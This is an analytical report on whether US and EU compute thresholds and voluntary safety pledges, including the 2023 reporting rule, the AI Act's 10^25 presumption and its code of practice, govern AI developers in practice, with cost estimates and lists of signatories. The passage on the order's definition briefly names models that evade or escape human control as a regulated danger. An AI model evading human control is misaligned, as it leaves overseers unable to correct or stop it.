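# Do compute thresholds or voluntary checklists amount to compute governance of AI developers in practice?

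## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Governments and companies have mostly used two kinds of rule to make developers of advanced artificial intelligence take safety precautions. Some laws apply only to developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train. Other rules, such as pledges, checklists of good practice and technical standards, are voluntary and set no compute threshold. Computation on the largest scale is expensive, so a law with a compute threshold applies only to rich developers. It is less obvious that a voluntary checklist would have the same effect, but it may if only those developers sign it or can afford to carry it out.

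Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is an example of a compute threshold. It required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though California has since put the same figure into state law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026, is an example of a voluntary checklist. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its reported terms include no figure for computation.

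Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. All six firms also appear on a list of models publicly known to have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, the lower threshold in European Union law. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, keeps the list, which stops around the middle of 2025 and has 33 models from twelve developers. Five of the developers are Chinese, French or Saudi. The accord does not mention training scale, but its signatories include every American developer on the list except Inflection.

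### Operations, training compute and thresholds

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition, that a chip carries out. It is usually called a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", after the number format that most AI training uses. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 per week. At that speed, a developer would need more than 50,000 of these chips to perform 10^25 operations in a week.

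A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds on practical grounds. More compute generally means a more capable model, a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it from outside. More compute also costs more, so a regulator can concentrate on well-funded developers and spare small ones. They want the threshold to serve only as an "initial filter" for choosing which models a regulator examines. The examination should then determine which precautions the developer must take. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that the threshold should be set to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

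Compute remains a rough proxy for capability, and it may be becoming a worse one. Developers now improve their models considerably with further training after the main run, often using little extra compute. Epoch AI has pointed out that if this continues, a developer could stay well below an existing compute threshold with a model far more capable than the ones legislators had in mind.

### Governing compute and counting it

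Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing power it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* on the grounds that hardware is physical. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but somebody has to make, ship, house and power chips, and a few companies dominate several steps of their manufacture. A government can therefore find out who has large numbers of chips, influence who gets them, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

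The American export controls of October 2022 are a clear example of compute governance. They prohibited the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations, which left them with less computing power than they would otherwise have bought. Under a reporting rule, a company that crosses 10^26 operations files a report and continues training without losing access to computing power.

Sastry and colleagues count the 2023 reporting rule as compute governance because reports let the government see large training runs. That is reasonable, but it puts a ban on chip sales and a notification form under one name, and the difference matters here. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.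 Four of the eight proposals give figures, and their strict thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A strict threshold clearly acts on compute because it caps how much anyone can use for training.

The thresholds that governments have adopted are much weaker than direct controls on compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European, American and British regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. The term "compute governance proper" is therefore best kept for measures that act directly on chips, cloud services or large training runs, which excludes thresholds that only determine who must file paperwork.

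De facto compute governance is an even looser notion. It covers any regime in which the compute a developer uses or can afford decides in practice whether the developer has duties, whatever the wording of the rule. Such a regime need not change how much compute anybody uses. A yes to this report's question would therefore mean that compute determines who carries the burden of AI rules, but would leave open whether those rules change what developers do.

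### What a threshold costs in dollars

Whether a threshold separates rich developers from the rest depends on what it costs to cross, which a short formula gives:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in real training. A chip rated at 10^15 operations a second, which is close to Nvidia's widely used H100, does 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour at an assumed utilisation of 40%. A run of 10^25 operations then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 takes ten times as many and costs about $139 million. With 10,000 chips, the smaller run would take 29 days and the larger more than nine months.

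Researchers routinely use the same relation in reverse, to calculate compute from hardware. Epoch AI estimated the compute for a 2020 image model whose developer had reported 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. It multiplied that time by the chip's 125 trillion operations a second and by 30% utilisation to get 8.1 × 10^21 operations. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models also include a hardware-based method.

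The three inputs are assumptions, and two of them look favourable to the developer. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, recommend 30% utilisation for language models and 40% for other kinds. Using 30% instead of 40% would raise every bill by a third. The $2 price is also low for late 2026. An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82. Advertised prices are higher, with a November median of $3.92 for on-demand rental in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

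Chips can be rented for less. *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026), a German stock-market report, says that spot customers of the cloud company Nebius paid an average of $1.34 an hour for an H100 over the 30 days to 6 December, against a list price of $4.50. But Nebius can take back a spot machine whenever a better-paying customer wants it, so spot machines are poorly suited to running thousands of chips together for a month.

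| H100 price per hour | 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation | 10^26 operations at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $1.34 (Nebius spot average) | $93 million | $124 million |
| $2.00 (the assumption above) | $139 million | $185 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, EconoTimes) | $190 million | $254 million |
| $3.92 (advertised median, Sarı) | $272 million | $363 million |

A run of 10^25 costs a tenth of each figure. A firm that buys a large block of capacity for months will negotiate its own price, so the table gives only a range. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which comes to about $50 million under the formula at the $2 price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the cost at "a few $10M's", which provides a rough outside check. Estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average,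 so the agreement is reassuring but doesn't confirm the formula.

All these sums cover only the final training run and leave out failed runs, experiments, staff and data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show that a final-run figure can mislead. Its developer reported direct costs under $6 million, but that sum omitted the cost of another model, R1, whose outputs had helped to train V3. For this reason, they want regulators to count a whole project's compute, with an exemption for work that only reduces risk. Heim and Koessler would count the main run and little else. A developer near a threshold could be above it under one method and below it under the other.

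A well-funded startup can raise $14 million, and Epoch AI's list at 10^25 includes Mistral and Inflection as well as Google and Meta. A cost of $139 million excludes far more firms, though not permanently. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26. Its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with low and high cases of 61 and 528 for 2030. If that is roughly right, a fixed threshold that covers only the largest developers today will soon cover others too.

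### Three routes

The simplest form of de facto compute governance is an explicit trigger, meaning a compute threshold written into the law itself. Compute then determines which developers have duties, unless the law adds another condition, such as a minimum revenue, that in practice determines who is covered.

A narrow pledge can cover only firms with a great deal of compute without setting a numerical threshold, either because the organisers invite only those firms or because the commitments are too expensive for anyone else to keep. The White House accord has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. A developer with a dozen staff could in principle sign up to all four, but it would probably have no independent directors to put on the committee.

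Another route is the hardened standard, a voluntary document that becomes compulsory in practice because a statute refers to it, a government buyer demands it or a large customer writes it into contracts. The accord could become one, since its text leaves room for legislators to adopt its measures later. The European Commission's guidelines describe a milder form of this in their section on the legal effects of following an approved code of practice. This route has the weakest connection to compute, because a hospital that requires a certificate from its software suppliers will require it regardless of how much compute they used for training.

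### Three tests

The same three questions apply to each regime:

1. Whom does the rule bind in fact?
2. Does compute explain why it binds them?
3. What happens to the developers it leaves out?

Answering the first means naming firms, because the text of a rule can be open to everyone while only six companies follow it.

The second is the hardest, because compute is correlated with revenue, number of users and political prominence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulators commonly use revenue and spending thresholds as well as compute ones, and any of them would pick out many of the same companies. The informative cases are those where these factors diverge. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who relies on machine-generated data uses a lot of compute for little money, while one who pays people to write data spends a lot of money and uses little compute. In the case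 of the accord, Microsoft did not sign, although Epoch AI counts it among the firms with enough hardware for large-scale training and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting. Compute may have been necessary to become a signatory, but it was evidently not sufficient.

Developers left out may simply save money. They may also lose a say in drafting the standards that later apply to them, or a customer who will buy only from firms that signed.

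### Two opposite complaints

People who object that AI rules are "really" about compute can mean either that the rules reach only large firms, and so miss dangerous small-scale work, or that they burden small developers. Sastry and colleagues partly concede the first complaint, warning that specialised models that need little compute could still do serious harm. They also report the second, noting that critics expect licences for large-scale compute to create barriers to competition and openings for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the firms it was supposed to restrain.

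The complaints about reach and burden need different evidence. To support the complaint about reach, a critic has to show which firms have duties and that there is real risk among those that have none. Compliance costs are irrelevant to this complaint. To support the complaint about burden, a critic has to show that small developers pay more, build less or leave the market because of the rule, ideally by comparing them with similar firms outside it. Evidence that a law binds many very large companies doesn't support the complaint about burden and, on its face, weakens it.

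Both complaints can still be true of one rule, but anyone who makes both needs to explain how a duty on large firms reaches small ones. Large firms might pass it down through contracts. Or the cost of training might fall until a fixed threshold covers smaller developers, for whom the same compliance cost is a larger share of the budget. Heim and Koessler foresaw this second possibility, and it is one of their reasons for thinking that regulators may need to raise thresholds over time.

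## The 2023 United States reporting rule at 10^26 operations

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call Executive Order 14110 the first living example of a compute threshold. It is also the simplest example of an explicit trigger, because compute alone decided who had to report, regardless of revenue or number of users.

### What the order required

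The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to report their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

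The order defined a dual-use foundation model mostly by its abilities. The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A training plan doesn't show whether a model will have these abilities, so the order required Commerce to set measurable conditions and included interim ones.

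| What the order covered | Interim threshold | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | more than 10^26 operations | $139 million of rented chips |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | more than 10^23 operations | $139,000 of rented chips |
| A computing cluster in a single data centre | 10^20 operations per second | about 100,000 H100-class chips |

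The dollar figures again assume 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. At that utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the general model threshold and the cluster threshold apply to developers of about the same size. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and a university laboratory or small biotechnology firm could afford to cross it.

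The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their records to assess whether American industry can supply the military. Commerce reasoned that because arms manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft and signals equipment, the government needed to know how many firms could build the most capable models and whether those models were reliable enough for defence work. On its face, the duty required developers to report test results, but not to run tests or to stop training if the results were alarming.

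Another clause of the order came closer to compute governance in the strict sense. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their chips to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

### The proposed rule and its cost

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the rule as a requirement for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers".

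The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require a developer to email the bureau each quarter if it planned, within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would reply with questions. The developer would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. After one notification, it would have to email the bureau for seven more quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

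The draft also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by treating the pair as one. It counted later stages such as fine-tuning as training, but did not explain whether a developer had to add separate runs together. Its definition of a cluster no longer required a single data centre, and it planned a separate survey for biological models.

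Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the paperwork to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, about two and a half full-time jobs. For 15 companies, that is 333 hours each. If a lawyer or engineer costs $200 an hour, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year, less than 1% of the price of one training run at 10^26 operations. Commerce's estimate covers only reporting, not security or testing.

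On this basis the department certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses, which it defined as having at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. The certification is plausible, since one run at the threshold would cost such a firm about three years' revenue. But startups pay for training with investors' money, so a company with 40 employees and almost no sales could count as small and still train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

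ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wanted the bureau to replace the proposal's compute threshold with thresholds based on model performance. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. A registry would have brought the rule closer to compute governance proper, because the government would have tracked hardware as well as developers' plans.

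Commerce adopted neither. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as a proposal that was never finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, and gave no reason specific to AI. It also required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders.

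No model known to exceed the general threshold of 10^26 operations was released while the order was in force. xAI released the first, Grok-3, the month after the order was revoked. Its training probably began before the revocation, so xAI may have had something to report.

### The case for compute as a trigger

The argument for using compute starts with scaling laws. Researchers have found that training a model with more compute lowers its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and a lower loss tends to come with greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people will rely on it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

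They prefer compute anyway because the better measures come too late. A regulator can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release, whereas a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who trains with less of it to stay below a threshold will, with the same methods, usually get a weaker model.

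Pistillo and colleagues list cost among six advantages of compute, and it is the one that matters most to small developers. A threshold of 10^26 operations spares small companies and universities, but one of 10^23 does not, because a training run of that size costs less than many research grants. They also suggest that compute could affect liability under ordinary law even where no threshold exists, since a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

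### What the threshold misses

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) makes the fullest case against compute thresholds. Its main evidence is that small models have improved very quickly. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion.

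These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear because they rank models by parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A small model trained on much more text can use as many operations as a large one. The rising scores are better evidence because they fit Hooker's explanation that cleaner data and better training methods get more out of each operation. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere policy primer that draws on the essay, identifies Hooker as head of the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere therefore had a stake in where governments set thresholds, and some of the small models that do well in the essay are its own.

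Hooker's criticism of the biological threshold is more damaging because that threshold was then in force. The order required a report on any biological model trained with more than 10^23 operations. The protein model xTrimoPGLM had already used six times that amount, and several others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. None seemed markedly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica and a version of Llama adapted for proteins both had biological abilities, but they probably fell outside the rule because biological sequences were not their main training data.

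Hooker also objects that no government had explained why it chose its figure. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, partly answers this objection. It proposes a threshold just above the compute of the best existing models, so that regulators examine each new generation before anyone knows what it can do. If testers find nothing alarming, the regulator raises the threshold. This explains why a threshold might sensibly catch almost no existing models, which Commerce acknowledged was true of 10^26, but not why it would stay fixed.

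The more serious gap is computation outside the main training run. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites estimates that improvements made after training can raise a model's performance as much as five to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10^26, yet it would fall below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler advised leaving fine-tuning out of the count because it uses little compute, usually about 1% of the main run's total and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of.

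That advice looks weaker in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the early focus on pre-training, the main training run, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have become more important. Reinforcement learning is further training in which a model is rewarded for good answers. Commerce's broad definition of training would have covered it, but no definition of training covers the compute needed when somebody uses the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European, American and British regimes and finds that none attaches any duty to the stage when a model is in use.

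In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. Under the earlier cost assumptions, the training bill would fall from $139 million to about $1.4 million, a difference that matters to small developers, although each use of the model would cost more. A developer can save even more by fine-tuning someone else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the original compute.

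Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object for a different reason. They argue that danger depends on use, and compare a heavy pickup truck driven at 10 miles an hour by a careful driver with a small Fiat driven at 90 by a teenager. On this view, a small model in a hospital may do more harm than a large one in a research laboratory. They want developers to disclose what data they trained a model on and what uses it suits. A model trained on North American hospital records, for example, may give unreliable answers in a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa.

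This argument is right about bias, unreliable answers and most everyday harm, but the 2023 order's definition concerned weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. A developer's statement of intended use offers little protection against a user who wants to do damage. Frazier and Reddie themselves leave room for using compute to trigger closer scrutiny.

### A first filter before testing

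By 2026, defenders and critics of compute thresholds disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. The defenders answer most of these objections with Heim and Koessler's idea of an initial filter, in which a threshold only selects models for testing. According to *Transformer*, without some cheap first measure, a regulator concerned about dangerous capabilities would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many startups and leave the market to companies that could pay. ITIF's performance thresholds have this problem, because somebody has to test a model to measure its performance.

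Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise legislators to allow for changes to the metric as well as the number. Ansari, who is much more critical, still considers training compute a useful first screen for potentially capable models.

Treating the threshold as a filter works well for harmless models above it, since a test would clear them at modest cost. It does much less about dangerous models below it, which nobody would test. Moving the threshold cannot solve both problems at once. Dangerous capabilities need less compute as methods improve, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but training is also getting cheaper, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge both reasons and do not claim to know which should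 prevail.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically with a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. A percentile would stop the share of regulated models from growing. But developers could no longer be sure before a training run whether it would be covered, and that certainty is one of the main advantages of using compute.

### Who was bound, and who was left out

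The 2023 rule produced little evidence for either side. The first test requires the names of the firms it bound, which are not in the public record. Commerce's proposal does not identify the companies that received the January 2024 survey, and the Defense Production Act protects their answers as confidential. The proposed rule formally applied to any American person or organisation, including universities, but the department estimated that in practice it would have applied to at most 15 large technology companies.

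Compute explains that result almost completely, since the rule had no other condition for general-purpose models. The rule could also have covered companies that were not developers, because a cloud company with a large enough cluster would have had to report it even if it trained no models of its own. The biological threshold is an exception, because it used compute as an explicit trigger but did not separate rich developers from poor ones.

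Developers below the threshold avoided little paperwork. Even if a firm with a dozen employees had crossed it, 333 hours would have been about 1.4% of the firm's annual working time. That gives little support to the complaint about burden, although a fixed threshold would have covered more firms over time, as the projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also imply. The complaint about reach is stronger, because a general-purpose model below 10^26 operations went unreported whatever it could do. How much that mattered is unknown, because the order lasted less than 15 months and the quarterly reports never began. There are therefore no filings to show whether developers trained smaller models to avoid reporting, or whether officials acted on anything they learned.

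## The European Union's 10^25 line and its voluntary code

The American reporting rule ended before it produced much evidence. The European Union's AI Act is still in force and combines a compute threshold with a voluntary checklist. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations have a legal duty to test them and reduce their risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet that duty, and also covers lighter duties that begin at 10^23 operations. Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, and about six of them are small.

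The Act puts these duties on the "provider" of a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the Union market under their own name. A company in California can therefore become a provider once Europeans can download its model or use it through a cloud service.

### How a model comes to have "systemic risk"

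The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Normally somebody would have to test the model to find out. But according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page of its online edition of the Act as the law stood on 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

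A presumption is a legal assumption that holds until someone disproves it, and here the burden of disproving it is on the provider. On the earlier cost assumptions, renting the chips for a run of this size would cost about $14 million.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A developer usually books its chips well in advance, so the notice will often be due before training has finished. The provider can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. If the Commission finds them unconvincing, the model stays classified as presenting systemic risk.

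According to the European Commission, a provider has the extra duties from the day its model crosses the threshold, even if it contests the classification. If it wins, the duties end only when it is told of the decision. A sensible developer would therefore prepare to comply while it argues its case.

The argument may be getting easier to make. A provider can claim that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, which have improved since legislators chose the threshold. Now that some models have passed 10^26 operations, a developer that has only just crossed 10^25 could plausibly say that its model is a generation behind. But it still has to write a substantiated case, and firms just above the threshold are likely to be poorer than those far above it.

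The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses criteria in an annex that it can update. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The power to designate models partly answers the complaint that compute thresholds miss dangerous small models, which was a serious weakness of the American rule. However, it works only if somebody notices the model. Providers of models above 10^25 operations must notify the Commission. The Act also covers models below the threshold that have high-impact capabilities, but their providers have no test as simple as a count of operations to tell them they are covered.

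Once a model is in the category, its provider has four extra duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

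The EU's rules go well beyond the American order, whose text required developers only to report test results. But they do not limit how much compute anyone may use, so they are not compute governance in the strict sense.

The threshold can change without a new statute. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary rule, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. As with the American threshold, better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

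The amendments the Union adopted in July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25. Epoch AI already lists well over the 10 to 20 models that Erben, Negele and colleagues wanted a threshold to capture. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's list includes older models that newer ones have overtaken, but the difference suggests that the threshold now covers more than frontier models.

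### The lower line and the one-third rule

Most of the Act's model rules start far below 10^25 operations. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission, developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. At the assumed prices, renting the chips for this costs $139,000.

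The 10^23 figure is only an indication. A model above it may be too narrow to count, and one below it may count if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the Union's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Training compute | Approximate chip cost | Usual position under the Act |
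|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 | up to $139,000 | Not a general-purpose model, so no duties under these rules |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | $139,000 to $14 million | Documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data |
| Above 10^25 | more than $14 million | All of the above, plus the four systemic-risk duties |

The middle row applies to many developers who could never afford a frontier model. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other documentation to companies that build products on the model. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law, including honoring rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it.

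Open-source developers have fewer duties. A provider that releases a model under a free licence, without monetising it, and publishes its weights and architecture need not produce either set of documentation or appoint a representative. It must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the safety duties still apply to a very large model released this way.

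Many small firms adapt someone else's model instead of training their own from scratch. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it documents what it changed and what new data it used. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the one-third test applies only to these downstream firms. When the original developer trains its own model further, the result still counts as the same model.

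Suppose a startup takes an open model trained with 10^24 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22, which is 1% of the original compute and costs about $14,000. To become a provider, the startup would have to use 33 times as much compute and spend about $463,000. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that.

The rule oddly favors firms that build on very large models. A firm modifying a model trained with 10^25 operations can spend about $4.6 million on chips before it becomes a provider, while one modifying a model trained with 10^23 reaches the limit at about $46,000. This gives a startup that wants to avoid paperwork a small incentive to build on a very large model instead of a modest one, in addition to the larger model's better performance.

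### What the code contains and what signing brings

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it with input from companies, researchers and civil society. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The Transparency chapter includes a form for recording the information that the Act requires, and the Copyright chapter helps providers put the required copyright policy in place. Both are meant for every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter sets out how to manage systemic risks. It concerns only providers whose models were trained with more than 10^25 operations or have otherwise been classed by the Commission as presenting systemic risk.

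The code covers methods in more detail than the law does, but it is not supposed to add duties. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the code's stated aim of helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Companies that sign can point to the code when the Commission asks how they comply. The Commission promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty than firms that prove compliance another way. Signatories also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the code consistently.

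The code offers slightly less than a full safe harbour. Under Article 53, a provider that follows a European harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, providers may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for this purpose. In practice the difference may be small, but a regulator could still ask whether a signatory had done what it promised.

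A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which means explaining to the Commission why its own methods are good enough. Meta, the best-known example, said it would not sign, as Kroet (2025) reported when the Commission announced the first signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to justify its transparency and copyright measures separately.

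### Who signed

As of 9 September 2026, the list of signatories had 21 names besides xAI. The Commission does not give their sizes. The table below sorts them roughly by number of staff, counting subsidiaries with their parent groups, and the boundaries between the rows are uncertain.

| Approximate size | Signatories of the whole code | On Epoch AI's list above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of staff (8) | Amazon, Anthropic, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
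| Roughly a hundred to several hundred (7) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Cohere, Domyn, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, WRITER | Mistral AI |
| Up to about a hundred (6) | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, Pleias | None |

Kroet counted about 26 companies among the first to sign in August 2025, so the list seems to have shrunk. It is unclear whether firms withdrew, merged or appear under other names.

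The Transparency and Copyright chapters bind the small signatories, but the Safety and Security chapter has no practical effect on them unless one of their models crosses the threshold or the Commission designates it. Article 56 of the Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers without a systemic-risk model limit their adherence to the ordinary duties, unless they explicitly ask to join the full code. A small firm's signature therefore doesn't show that it has taken on the same work as Google.

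Some of these firms also have commercial reasons to sign. Bria AI, for example, trains the image generators it sells on licensed pictures, so a public copyright commitment suits its business. Small firms can also be well funded. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, has few staff but has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

Epoch AI identified twelve developers with models above 10^25 operations, and only five of them have signed the Safety and Security chapter: Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, Nvidia, Inflection and four Chinese or Saudi developers have not. Some of these seven may not offer such a model in the Union, in which case they would have no compliance to demonstrate there. Amazon and Microsoft are missing from Epoch AI's list but may have crossed the threshold since its coverage ended.

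Compute does not predict who signs the code. Most full signatories are not known to have trained a model above 10^25 operations, and most developers known to have done so are not signatories. Compute does largely determine which developers have safety duties, whether or not they sign. This is almost the reverse of the White House accord, whose signatories were among the developers using the most compute.

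### What small firms get

The Act makes some allowance for size. Under Article 56, the reporting commitments in a code should reflect differences in the participants' size and capacity. The one-third rule and the open-source exemption also help small firms, though both apply to firms of any size.

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave smaller companies more help, but mostly with parts of the Act other than the duties on general-purpose models. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, they extended existing concessions for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up. These concessions include a simpler documentation form for products that need a conformity assessment, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised programmes for testing new systems) and capped fines. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter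 Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models.

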